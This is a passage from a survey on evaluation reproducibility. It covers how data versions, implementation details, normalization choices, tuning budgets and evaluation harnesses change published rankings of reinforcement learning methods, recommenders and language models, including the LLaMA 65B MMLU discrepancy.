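Offline benchmarks add another version number, because the recorded data can change as well as the simulator. The most common benchmark, D4RL, has versions v0, v1 and v2 of its MuJoCo data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the method CQL, took most of its baseline scores from the paper that introduced D4RL. Later authors then copied CQL's scores. The developers of Decision Transformer, a method that treats control as predicting a sequence, ran it on v2 data and compared it with CQL's published scores on v0. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the two may not be comparable. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) found that papers did not always state their version, and attributes some of the conflicting results in the literature to mixed versions.

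*Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how far such scores can differ. Its table lists published scores beside re-runs for two older methods, PLAS and MOPO, on five data sets. "Medium" data come from a half-trained controller, "medium-replay" data from that controller's training, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of half-trained and expert controllers.

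| Data set | PLAS, published | PLAS, re-run | MOPO, published | MOPO, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 43.9 | 41.8 | 72.1 | 66.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 39.4 | 44.8 | 72.4 | 57.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 96.6 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 104.4 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 30.2 | 67.7 | 85.2 | 54.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 44.6 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |

The order of the two methods reverses on three of the five datasets. The clearest reversal is on HalfCheetah medium-expert. On Walker2d medium the re-runs are nearly tied, and on Walker2d medium-replay they vary so much that chance could explain part of the change. PLAS dates from 2020, when most papers used v0 data, so the data version may explain its jump on Walker2d. But the researchers also used their own implementations and did not isolate the cause.

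Newer data sets do not solve this problem for anyone who wants to use old scores. *Minari* (2026) describes D4RL as still the default benchmark, although the software behind its data is no longer maintained, and provides regenerated versions. Six algorithms scored between 87 and 96 on Minari's HalfCheetah medium data, while four other methods scored between 45 and 77 on D4RL's version in the 2024 re-runs. Different algorithms account for some of the gap, but the controllers labelled "medium" probably also differ in skill. Minari's maze tasks normalize scores with different reference returns from D4RL's, and *Minari* warns against comparing these scores with published results. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics package also explain that its rebuilt D4RL environments are configured differently from the originals.

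### How much of PPO's lead came from its code

Henderson and colleagues found large differences between public implementations of one algorithm. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified code details that can produce such differences. It compared TRPO with its successor, PPO. Both try to stop the policy from changing too much in one update. TRPO does this by solving a constrained optimization problem, while PPO uses clipping, a rule that takes less computation and removes the incentive to move the policy beyond a set distance. Researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's better scores.

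PPO's standard code also contains nine additions that its paper barely describes or leaves out. They include rescaling the rewards, normalizing what the agent observes, choosing the initial weights in a special way and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without such additions and averaged each return over at least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
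|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the top and bottom rows, where PPO scores higher on all three robots. Giving TRPO the additions removes about half of PPO's lead on Walker2d and nine tenths of it on Hopper, and puts TRPO well ahead on Humanoid. The Humanoid result probably overstates TRPO's advantage, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but kept PPO's standard combination.

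They also trained a version of PPO without clipping, again after searching for the best additions. It beat the bare version of PPO, which has clipping, on all three robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full algorithm in this experiment. That is roughly true on Humanoid, but on Walker2d PPO without clipping scored 2,867 and the full algorithm scored 3,292, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

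Later work also found that such details matter. The same survey describes a 2021 study of 250,000 agents, in which observation normalization, initial weights and the learning-rate schedule explained most of the variation, and a 2022 catalogue of 37 details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari. According to the survey, the most consequential detail is how the code treats a time limit. When a robot falls, its future reward is zero, but a walking robot stopped by the clock could have gone on earning reward. If the code treats a time limit as a fall, the agent learns wrong values near every time limit.

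These details belong to the agent rather than the evaluation protocol, since they change how it learns. They affect comparison tables in much the same way, though, because a new method's lead over a copied TRPO score may come from additions that would also have helped TRPO.

### Normalization

Normalization alone can reverse a ranking, even if every raw score is correct. Suppose agents A and B each play two games in which random play scores 0. A typical human scores 100 on the first game and 1,000 on the second, and the world records are 1,000 and 2,000.

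| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean, human = 1 | Mean, record = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 400 | 200 | (4.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 2.1 | (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25 |
| Agent B | 100 | 1,400 | (1.0 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.2 | (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.40 |

Agent A wins if the reference is a typical human, and agent B wins if it is the world record. This happens because dividing by a reference score gives each game a weight. A leads by 300 points on the first game and B leads by 1,200 on the second, so A has the higher mean only if

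300 / (reference on game 1) > 1,200 / (reference on game 2)

That requires the second reference to be more than four times the first. The human scores differ by a factor of ten and the records by a factor of two. Neither choice is wrong, but normalizing by human scores rewards A for beating an easy human score by a wide margin.

Real reference scores differ by more than this. The usual human baseline for Atari comes from players whom Toromanoff and colleagues describe as beginners. On that scale, the median world record is about 4,400 percent, and Rainbow's published median is about 200 percent, which sounds superhuman. When scores are normalized by the world records instead, Rainbow's median is 4.2 percent.

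The choice between mean and median can also change which agent ranks first. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives record-normalized scores for two later and much stronger agents. Go-Explore has the higher mean (71.80 percent against 71.26), while GDI-H3 has the higher median (50.63 against 50.50). The two are practically tied, but a table that reported only the mean or only the median would still rank one above the other.

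Outside reinforcement learning, a setting as minor as the range of pixel values can have the same effect. A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a slightly altered image that the classifier would label differently, such as a handwritten 7 changed just enough to count as a 9. One measure of its quality is the IM2 score, for which lower is better:

IM2 = (squared difference between two reconstructions of the image) / (sum of the absolute pixel values)

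The reconstructions come from two neural networks, one trained only on images of the target class and the other on all classes. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, took the explanations that three methods produced for handwritten digits. They scored them once with pixels running from −0.5 to 0.5 and once with pixels from 0 to 1, and trained new networks for each range. Two of the methods, which they call GL and GEN, got these scores (multiplied by 100):

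| Method | Pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 | Pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GL | 0.53 | 1.94 |
| GEN | 0.17 | 1.47 |

GEN is better in both columns, but someone who measured GL at 0.53 and copied 1.47 for GEN would conclude that GL is almost three times better. Much of the shift comes from the black pixels that make up most of a digit image. Each one adds 0.5 to the denominator on the first scale and nothing on the second, so scores on the first scale are much lower. The change of scale multiplies GL's score by 3.7 and GEN's by 8.6, so no single conversion factor would fix the copied number.

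The mismatch also occurs in published work. Hvilshøj and colleagues found two papers whose IM2 scores differ by about a factor of ten. One paper used the first pixel range and the other used the second, and the researchers believe this explains part of the difference.

Measures that compare a predicted outline with the true one also have hidden settings. Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, built four types of artificial prediction for 300 images and ranked the types under a standard protocol. They also tried 22 variations of the protocol, most of which changed one rule. Nine variations changed the ranking, and one reversed four of the six pairs. The artificial predictions have deliberately different flaws, so the ranking of real models may change less often.

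One of their variations is an almost perfect example of a constant offset between protocols. A fifth of the images contained nothing to find. When the prediction for such an image is also empty, the standard protocol gives a score of 0 and the variation gives 1. Every type of prediction gained exactly 0.200 under the variation, so the ranking did not change. But an author who copied the second-best type's score under the variation, 0.752, into a table of standard scores could move it to first place, ahead of the best type's 0.700.

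### When a documented protocol makes copying safe

These cases also suggest when an author can safely copy a score. Toromanoff and colleagues compared Rainbow with DQN without retraining DQN. They took its scores from Machado and colleagues, who had published the rules, the settings and the full learning curves. They then scored their own agents with the same five-minute limit. The one known difference left was that the new agents chose an action every four frames and DQN every five. Machado and colleagues treat that interval as part of the agent's design, so the comparison is reasonable.

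Engstrom and colleagues printed PPO scores copied from OpenAI's code repository beside their own results. Both sets of scores came from the same algorithm, code-level additions and environment version. The copied score was 4 percent higher on Walker2d (3,424 against 3,292) and 8 percent lower on Hopper (2,316 against 2,513). The copied scores were close enough to show that PPO beats the plain version of TRPO, but not to rank PPO against its nearest rivals. On Hopper, the re-run PPO scored highest of the five variants, but the copied score would put it third, behind TRPO with the additions and PPO without clipping.

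Authors can supply much of the necessary information with little extra work. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), a comparison of offline methods, lists the data set version in every row of its full D4RL table, and the caption names the four methods that the researchers ran themselves. Publishing the raw score for each task also helps, because readers can then apply any normalization. The DeepMind Control Suite avoids the normalization issue by limiting every task's return to between 0 and 1,000.

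A fixed protocol covers only the rules its designers thought of. Machado and colleagues wrote a protocol to make Atari results comparable, but Toromanoff and colleagues found that it left the time limit open. Keeping the rules unchanged can also preserve a bad test. Researchers who stay on an old MuJoCo version keep their scores comparable with earlier work, but they also keep giving robots a reward for being healthy when they are not. The Farama Foundation's approach of fixing the bugs, raising the version number and keeping the old code seems the best compromise, if authors state which version they used and somebody keeps the old code running.

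## Published comparisons re-run as a whole

Changing one seed, rule or software version at a time shows how a ranking can go wrong. To measure how often published rankings are wrong, researchers have to retrain every method in a comparison under common conditions and count how many of the original claims that one method beats another still hold. Replications rarely report that count, but several give enough detail to work it out, or at least to show which way the evidence points. Most of these replications date from 2019 to 2022 and cover methods that newer ones have since replaced.

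### Rainbow with more updates

In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict what an Atari game will do next and trains its agent mostly inside that learned model. They compared it on the 26 games of Atari 100k with a version of Rainbow that they had tuned for such short training. SimPLe beat Rainbow on 20 games, which seemed to show that learning a model of the game saves a lot of data.

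But SimPLe's agent trained far more per step of play. Rainbow normally updates its network once every four steps, while SimPLe's agent gets 800,000 simulated steps after every 6,400 real ones, or 125 for each real step. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, gave Rainbow eight updates per step, 32 times the usual rate, and adjusted a few related settings. Rainbow and SimPLe then each won 13 of the 26 games. Kielak's Rainbow also beat the SimPLe team's tuned Rainbow on all 26. On Freeway, where SimPLe's advantage had been greatest, SimPLe scored 16.7, the SimPLe team's Rainbow scored 0.1 and Kielak's Rainbow scored 25.

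Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) had already tried the same idea in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*. They made Rainbow update after every step, changed two other settings and trained it five times per game. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps, was about 25 percent ahead after 100,000, and beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games. These two versions of Rainbow are the OTR and DER agents that Agarwal and colleagues later trained 100 times each.

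Both replications found that SimPLe no longer led, but they are weaker evidence that Rainbow is ahead. If every game were a coin toss, Rainbow would win 17 or more of 26 about 8 percent of the time. Neither group retrained SimPLe, so their comparisons also rest on copied scores, and a difference in protocol could explain part of the result. The copying is understandable, since Kielak reports that SimPLe takes more than three weeks to train and the modified Rainbow less than a day.

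Kielak ran a similar test on Episodic Backward Update (EBU), which learns from whole games, working backward from the end. EBU's published scores beat DQN's on 20 of 25 games. When Kielak let DQN update four times as often, EBU came out ahead on only 14. If each game were a coin toss, EBU would win 14 or more about a third of the time, and 20 or more about once in 500 tries.

### Offline methods in one codebase

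Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, wrote ten offline methods into one library and trained each four times on 30 D4RL data sets, using the original developers' settings where they could. They report that their scores closely matched the published ones, where those existed, and sometimes beat them. This is reassuring for anyone copying scores from the same version of the data, but they don't report how often the methods ranked in the same order as in the published results.

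Their results also show that newer methods do not always beat older ones. AWAC, a 2020 method that recent papers often omit, averaged 62.0 across all 30 data sets, while IQL, from 2021, averaged 61.9. Only ReBRAC did better, with 76.0. Four of the five people who built the library also developed ReBRAC, so they probably knew best how to run it.

The ranking of methods depends on when the researchers take the score. Tarasov and colleagues list each method's score at the end of training and its best score at any point. Between the two overall averages, 11 of the 45 pairs of methods change places, and Decision Transformer drops from fourth place to ninth. Several of these swaps involve gaps of less than a point, which are too small to resolve with four runs, but papers differ in which of the two scores they report. The kind of task matters even more. EDAC had the highest average on the simulated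 walking robots, 92.9, but scored zero on all six tasks in which an ant-like robot crosses a maze.

In a more recent re-run, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on nine data sets. They note in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that papers in this field typically copy baseline scores directly from earlier publications. They found that no method did well on every data set. ReBRAC was best on five of the nine for at least one amount of tuning, and IQL on four.

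Three of the ten methods, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, learn a model of the environment from the recorded data. On the data sets that don't involve walking robots, they never ranked above sixth and never beat behavioral cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. Their developers had tested them only on MuJoCo tasks, so the original tables could not show this weakness. Jackson and colleagues do not give a reversal rate either.

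### QMIX and its successors

QMIX, from 2018, trains a team of agents that share one reward. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and a small network combines the estimates into a value for the team. The network is restricted so that a rise in one agent's value can never lower the team's. VDN, an older method, adds the agents' values together. Several later methods loosened or changed QMIX's way of combining values, and their developers reported beating QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge.

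Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that these methods also differed from QMIX in their code-level details, such as the rule for adjusting the network's weights and the amount of past experience kept for training. They searched for good settings for QMIX and six of its rivals in the same way and trained each method five times. None of the six beat QMIX on average:

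| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| QMIX | 94.9 |
| Qatten | 92.7 |
| QPLEX | 92.5 |
| WQMIX | 90.5 |
| VMIX | 67.4 |
| DOP | 44.1 |
| LICA | 29.2 |

VDN, which is simpler than any of them, scored 91.2. These averages cover nine difficult StarCraft maps and, for every method except Qatten, a predator-prey game.

The top four methods are too close to rank with five runs. Nearly all of QMIX's lead over Qatten comes from one very hard map, where QMIX won 75 percent of battles and Qatten won 62 percent. Hu and colleagues also searched for settings on that map and one other. The re-run therefore undermines the claim that the newer methods are better than QMIX, but it doesn't show that QMIX is the best. The published results were already inconsistent, since QPLEX and DOP had beaten QMIX in the papers that introduced them and lost to it in a third paper.

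An earlier set of claims held up better when re-run. The 2019 paper that introduced the StarCraft benchmark had ranked QMIX above VDN, COMA (which trains the agents with a shared critic) and IQL (in which each agent learns alone). In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) trained nine methods on 25 tasks, with five runs each. The final runs alone took about 139,000 hours of processor time, or 16 years on a single core.

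The table of returns in Papoudakis and colleagues' paper allows a rough count of how many published orderings held, which they do not calculate. QMIX beat COMA on all five of their StarCraft tasks, IQL on four and VDN on three, so it kept its lead in 12 of 15 comparisons. The original claim was about performance over all the maps, so the three exceptions are not strictly reversals, but one of them is large. On that map, IQL averaged a return of 21.2 and QMIX averaged 16.0.

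The choice of maps can remove an algorithm's lead without any new training. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2019 paper's original runs on 14 maps and confirmed that QMIX was ahead. When they kept only six maps, two each of easy, medium and hard, as is typical in the literature, QMIX and VDN were level and VDN learned faster. They were looking for an example, and there are 3,003 ways to pick six maps from 14, so this shows that the selection can change the result but not how often it does.

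Gorsane and colleagues also audited 75 papers on cooperative agents from 2016 to 2022. Published scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft map varied widely. Differences in game version and training length explained some of the spread, but scores still differed when papers matched on both and on every other detail they mentioned. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

### Recommenders, image search and forecasting

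Other fields have the same problem as reinforcement learning. The clearest count comes from research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach raised the problem in a 2019 conference paper, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*. The longer version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, covers neural methods published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, all presented as substantial progress. Simple techniques, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, could outperform 11 of the 12 methods that the researchers managed to reproduce. The count excludes the methods that could not be reproduced, which may be no better.

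The field has not fixed the problem since. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, cite evidence that three popular evaluation frameworks, Elliot, RecBole and Cornac, give significantly different results for the same algorithm even when researchers match the settings. This happens even with a method that recommends the most popular items to everyone. Most studies report a single run, and the differences caused by the frameworks' default choices are sometimes larger than the improvements that papers claim. The paper is an opinion piece based on other people's experiments, so it gives no count of its own.

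Metric learning trains networks to place similar images close together, for example to search a photo collection. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) concludes that gains reported as large over several years were marginal at best. This conclusion covers the size of the gains, not how many pairs of methods changed places in the ranking.

Long-term time-series forecasting, such as predicting electricity use, has a much more uniform protocol than reinforcement learning. Papers use the same data sets, forecasting distances (96, 192, 336 and 720 time steps) and two error measures, which should make copying numbers safer. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that the shared protocol has created a different problem, because researchers now compete for small gains on it and may lose sight of whether the forecasts are any good. Even a correct ranking can therefore be a poor guide to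 which method to use.

### How many published orderings survived

The table lists each replication that retrained methods or reanalyzed the original runs, along with the number of orderings it tested where such a number exists.

| Replication | Methods and tasks | Choice of settings | Published orderings that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Hasselt and colleagues | Rainbow against copied SimPLe scores, 26 games | A few changes, no exhaustive tuning | 0 of 1. SimPLe led on at most 9 games, down from 20 |
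| Kielak | Rainbow and DQN against copied scores, 26 and 25 games | More updates, with the best rate chosen for Rainbow | 1 of 2. EBU stayed ahead of DQN, but SimPLe only tied with Rainbow |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | 9 methods, 25 tasks | Separate search for each method | No reversal rate. QMIX led in 12 of 15 StarCraft comparisons |
| Hu and colleagues | 9 methods, 10 tasks | Same search pattern for each method | 0 of 6. No rival beat QMIX |
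| Gorsane and colleagues | 4 methods, 14 maps, original runs | Unchanged | 3 of 3 on all maps. The lead over VDN vanished on 6 maps |
| Tarasov and colleagues | 10 methods, 30 data sets | Original settings where possible | No reversal rate. Scores mostly matched |
| Jackson and colleagues | 10 methods, 9 data sets | Equal budgets | No reversal rate. No method did well everywhere |
| *A Troubling Analysis* | 12 neural recommenders against simple methods | Consistent set of simple baselines | 1 of 12 |

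The total of the last column is not an error rate for published tables. Researchers usually re-run a comparison because they already suspect it, and a replication that overturns a result is easier to publish than one that confirms it. Both lower the survival rate. The first two rows are also not independent, because they test the same claim against the same copied SimPLe scores. The broad re-runs, which researchers did not design around one suspicious claim, look better, but they don't report a rate.

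Copying doesn't explain all the low counts. The SimPLe team trained their own Rainbow, but the comparison still misled readers because that baseline was weak. EBU's lead shrank because DQN had learned from each step less often. So a table can have the wrong order even when its authors ran every method themselves.

### When the re-run baseline is the unfair one

The main objection to re-running is that a re-run can contain bugs, as OpenAI found with its Atari code, or use poor settings. The original developers' number may then represent the method more fairly, even if it comes from a different protocol.

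The SimPLe team tuned their Rainbow agent for short training but did not disclose its settings, and it lost to Kielak's agent on every game. Anyone who used the SimPLe team's version as the baseline for two hours of play would have badly underestimated Rainbow.

Replicators with no rival method to promote also struggle to reproduce published scores. Tarasov and colleagues found that CQL's published settings gave worse results than its developers reported on most tasks, and they had to tune it heavily for each group of tasks. The ant mazes needed a critic network with five hidden layers, which worsened results on the other tasks. Even after tuning, CQL averaged 1.5 on a set of robot-hand tasks where behavioral cloning averaged 48.2. The researchers say these tasks need a further search for settings, so their CQL score reflects the limits of their tuning as well as those of the method.

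Copying a method's settings exactly does not always reproduce its performance. CQL and IQL have reference versions written in JAX, a programming framework for neural networks. When Tarasov and colleagues used the same settings in PyTorch, another framework, the methods sometimes did much worse, as IQL did on the Hopper tasks.

Janssens (2025), in *How Stable are Baselines*, tested whether the choice of library changes how methods rank. He trained the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3 in three popular libraries, five times each. Their order mostly held when every library used the same settings, but not when each used its defaults, which many researchers use when they need a quick baseline. Janssens also describes an experiment by Hundal and colleagues, who ran PPO with its original settings from five codebases on 56 Atari games. Three codebases produced superhuman scores in half of the experiments,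 and the other two in less than 15 percent.

Testing methods under equal conditions can put some at a disadvantage. The developers of LICA, the weakest method in the QMIX re-run, had used a critic network with about 29.7 million parameters. Hu and colleagues cut this to 389,000. They also collected experience from eight copies of the game at once instead of the developers' 32. LICA's score of 29.2 may be a fair result for a small critic, but it is weak evidence of how well the published method performs.

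The objection doesn't make copied numbers safe, because the original developers may also have tuned badly. Hu and colleagues compared QMIX under its usual settings with a version that they tuned separately for each of 15 StarCraft maps. The average win rate rose from about 75 percent to 98 percent, and on one map it rose from 0 to 100. The average gain of 23 points is five times the gap between QMIX and WQMIX in the re-run, so an author who copied QMIX's older scores could have beaten them with a worse method and good settings. Older methods are especially exposed to this problem, because their published scores predate what researchers have since learned about training.

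An author can guard against both errors by reporting the published and re-run scores for each important baseline, and claiming an improvement only over the higher one. This is slightly unfair to the new method, since the higher of two noisy scores is too high on average, but any lead that remains holds whichever score a reader trusts.

### What an equal tuning budget settles

Replicators can be more thorough by giving every method the same amount of tuning and reporting that amount, but papers seldom do this. Jackson and colleagues point out that many offline reinforcement learning papers report a score after trying many settings in the live environment, even though the purpose of the field is to learn without it. If one team tried five settings and another tried fifty, their scores differ partly because of the extra tuning.

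Jackson and colleagues simulate a user who has a limited number of test episodes:

1. Fix a range for each of a method's settings and keep it the same for every data set. They took the ranges from the original papers.
2. Draw settings at random from these ranges and train one policy with each draw. They trained 20 policies per method on each data set.
3. Run every policy for many episodes and store the scores.
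4. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random and let a simple program decide which one to try next. It sees the score of one episode at a time and favors policies that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
5. After a given number of episodes, take the policy that looks best and record its true average score.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 hundreds of times and average the results.

The result is a curve for each method showing how good a policy the user can expect after 1, 10 or 100 test episodes. Most papers report only the far end of this curve, where the user can test without limit. Training this many policies used to be slow, but the team's code trains CQL on one data set in about 10 minutes, compared with three hours in the CORL library. At the speeds they report, the whole comparison would take roughly two weeks on one graphics chip.

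A single ranking may not exist, because which method is better can depend on how many policies a user can test. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) describes this for two older methods, CRR and BREMEN. One is preferable for a user who can test fewer than eight policies and the other for a user who can test eight or more, so two papers could rank them in opposite orders and both be right.

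Testing more policies can make the choice worse at first. Suppose one policy always scores 80, and several erratic ones score 100 in three episodes out of ten and 20 otherwise, for an average of 44. A user who tries the steady policy and one erratic policy once each will pick the erratic one 30 percent of the time, and can expect an average of 69. With four erratic policies, the user will pick an erratic one 76 percent of the time, and can expect only 53. Jackson and colleagues found this pattern among ReBRAC policies trained on a Hopper data set, and call the erratic ones distractor policies. The effect fades as the user gathers more episodes per policy.

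Giving every method the same number of trials shows whether a published lead came from extra trials. If an older method then catches up, the original table is no longer evidence that the new idea helps. Using the same number also evens out the effect of luck, because the best of 50 attempts gains more from chance than the best of five.

Re-running each method with twenty random draws of its settings doesn't show how good each method can be. A method with two settings and three plausible values for each has nine combinations, while one with five such settings has 243. Twenty draws will cover the first well but less than a tenth of the second. This favors simple methods, which is reasonable if the question is what a busy user will get, but finding out which idea has more potential requires a different experiment.

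The choice of ranges also matters as much as the number of trials. Ranges from the original papers reflect the developers' own tuning, which for MOPO, MOReL and COMBO covered only MuJoCo. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that poorly fitting settings partly explain why these methods did badly outside MuJoCo. The QMIX re-run has a similar bias. Hu and colleagues searched the same code-level options for every method, but they had chosen those options by finding what helped QMIX.

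No budget can make up for a narrow set of tasks or a bug in the shared code. Replicators usually check for bugs by testing whether the new code reproduces the published scores under the published conditions, as both CORL and Jackson and colleagues did. A match is reassuring, but after a mismatch the replicator has to work out whether the new code or the published score is wrong, and that can take a lot of tuning, as it did for CQL.

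Few authors will repeat this much work for every paper, so some groups now publish tuned baselines for others to reuse. The LensKit Codex, which Said and colleagues describe as work in progress, will provide standard results and settings for common recommendation methods on public data sets. Tarasov and colleagues released their training logs for the same purpose. Copying from such a source is much safer than copying from a competitor's table, but any mistake in the source spreads to everyone who uses it. An author who takes CQL's average of 1.5 on the robot-hand tasks from CORL will have an easy baseline to beat, and will learn only from the accompanying text that CORL's creators were not satisfied with that result.

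## Language model scores measured again by someone else

Checking a published score takes much less computation for a language model than for a reinforcement learning agent, because the language model is already trained. An outsider can send the same questions to the same model and compare the results. Developers seldom publish such checks. Türkoğlu found a third party's evaluation in only eight of the 40 model reports he examined. But outside testers have now re-measured enough scores to show where their results tend to match the developers' and where they don't.

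### What varies when the model stays the same

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each. It leaves an evaluator few choices, but they still have to write the instruction, set the temperature and write a rule that finds the chosen letter in the reply. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of new models, compared four public harnesses for GPQA Diamond in a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard. Each harness used a different instruction, and the default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

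These differences now seem to matter little on this test. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, and got scores from 74 to 80 percent. With so few questions, repeated runs of a single setup vary about as much. The rules for extracting answers can matter more for weak models. Three older models scored 13 to 15 percent in Epoch AI's own runs, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because answers that didn't follow the required format were marked wrong.

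The number of solved examples in the prompt can also change a score, as it did for the small models that Li and Ni tested. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for using non-standard prompting when reporting scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A developer can also let the model answer each question many times and submit the most common answer.

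Agent scores depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and passes its actions to a computer. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. Infrastructure problems can also affect scores, and because of them OpenAI scored its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Counting the other 23 as failures would lower a score of 70 percent to about 67.

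For open models, the evaluator also has to choose a provider, a company that runs the weights on its own computers. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers with everything else fixed, and the scores differed for every model. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers. Others set token limits below what gpt-oss-120B needs for GPQA Diamond, which is 32,000 or more tokens (word fragments). The setting for how long the model should reason did not reach Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between two ways of connecting to its own model on a version of the customer-service test tau-bench.

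### LLaMA 65B at 63.7 and 48.8

The best-known disagreement over a language model's score dates from 2023 and involves models that are now obsolete. LLaMA 65B, from Meta, was the top model on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, but its MMLU score there was far below the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the harness. The company ran eight models through three programs that all claimed to measure MMLU. All three put five solved examples in the prompt and worded the questions almost identically, but they decided differently what the model had answered:

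1. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and took the highest.
2. Stanford's harness, HELM, took the most probable next token from the model's whole vocabulary. The answer was wrong if that token was anything but the correct letter.
3. The EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used, calculated the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, and took the highest.

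| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B beats LLaMA 65B by 3.9 points under the EleutherAI harness and loses by 6.6 or more under the other two. Switching from the original code to the EleutherAI harness reverses the order of five of the 28 pairs among the eight models, and all five include a Falcon model. Someone who measured Falcon 40B at 52.7 and copied LLaMA 65B's 63.7 from an earlier paper would report a gap of 11 points in LLaMA's favor, larger than the gap under any single harness.

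The score difference varied by model, as it did on Tau2-Bench. Moving from the original code to the EleutherAI harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 14.8 points and Falcon 40B's by 3.1, but raised Falcon 7B's by 9.6.

Scoring whole answers is the most likely cause, since the two programs that scored only the letter agreed to within 2.4 points on every model. A bug may also have contributed. A user in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* reported that a later version of the EleutherAI harness fixed a bug in how it split text into tokens, which raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. Volunteers then rewrote the MMLU test in that harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began running every model on the leaderboard again.

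### Same label, different calculation

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the LLaMA case as a reason for building the shared collection that Reuel and colleagues drew on. By May 2026 the collection held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. It keeps conflicting scores side by side, but the platform that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in 98 percent of the rows.

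One of their examples concerns perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). A program adds up the model's prediction errors, called the loss, and averages them:

perplexity = e^(total loss / number of units)

Some scripts compute perplexity by averaging the loss over tokens, and others average it over words. Each model's total loss is the same either way, but OPT-6.7B has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, and Llama-2-7B has 5.47 and 8.79. Llama's figure grows more because it splits the text into about 28 percent more tokens than words, compared with about 5 percent more for OPT.

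Researchers use perplexity, where lower is better, to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If a team measured the original Llama-2-7B at 8.79 per word and copied a figure of 5.60 per token for a compressed version, the compressed model would seem much better than the original, although it is slightly worse on the same scale.

Batzner and colleagues also re-ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their results with the official ones question by question. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of the scores matched, which is what random sampling would produce. Two of the larger mismatches had mechanical causes. On one benchmark, the re-run used the same recipe as the official run but drew different questions, because another program had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers,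 all scored zero. In the re-run, Pythia produced text and scored low but above zero.

An average would have hidden most of this. If 8 percent of the answers change but the gains and losses cancel, the average stays the same, and empty answers can't be told apart from wrong ones.

The collection also shows that changing the scaffold can affect closely related models in opposite ways. On CORE-Bench Hard, replacing the benchmark's own scaffold with Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one of two Claude Opus versions and lowered the other's.

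### o3 on FrontierMath

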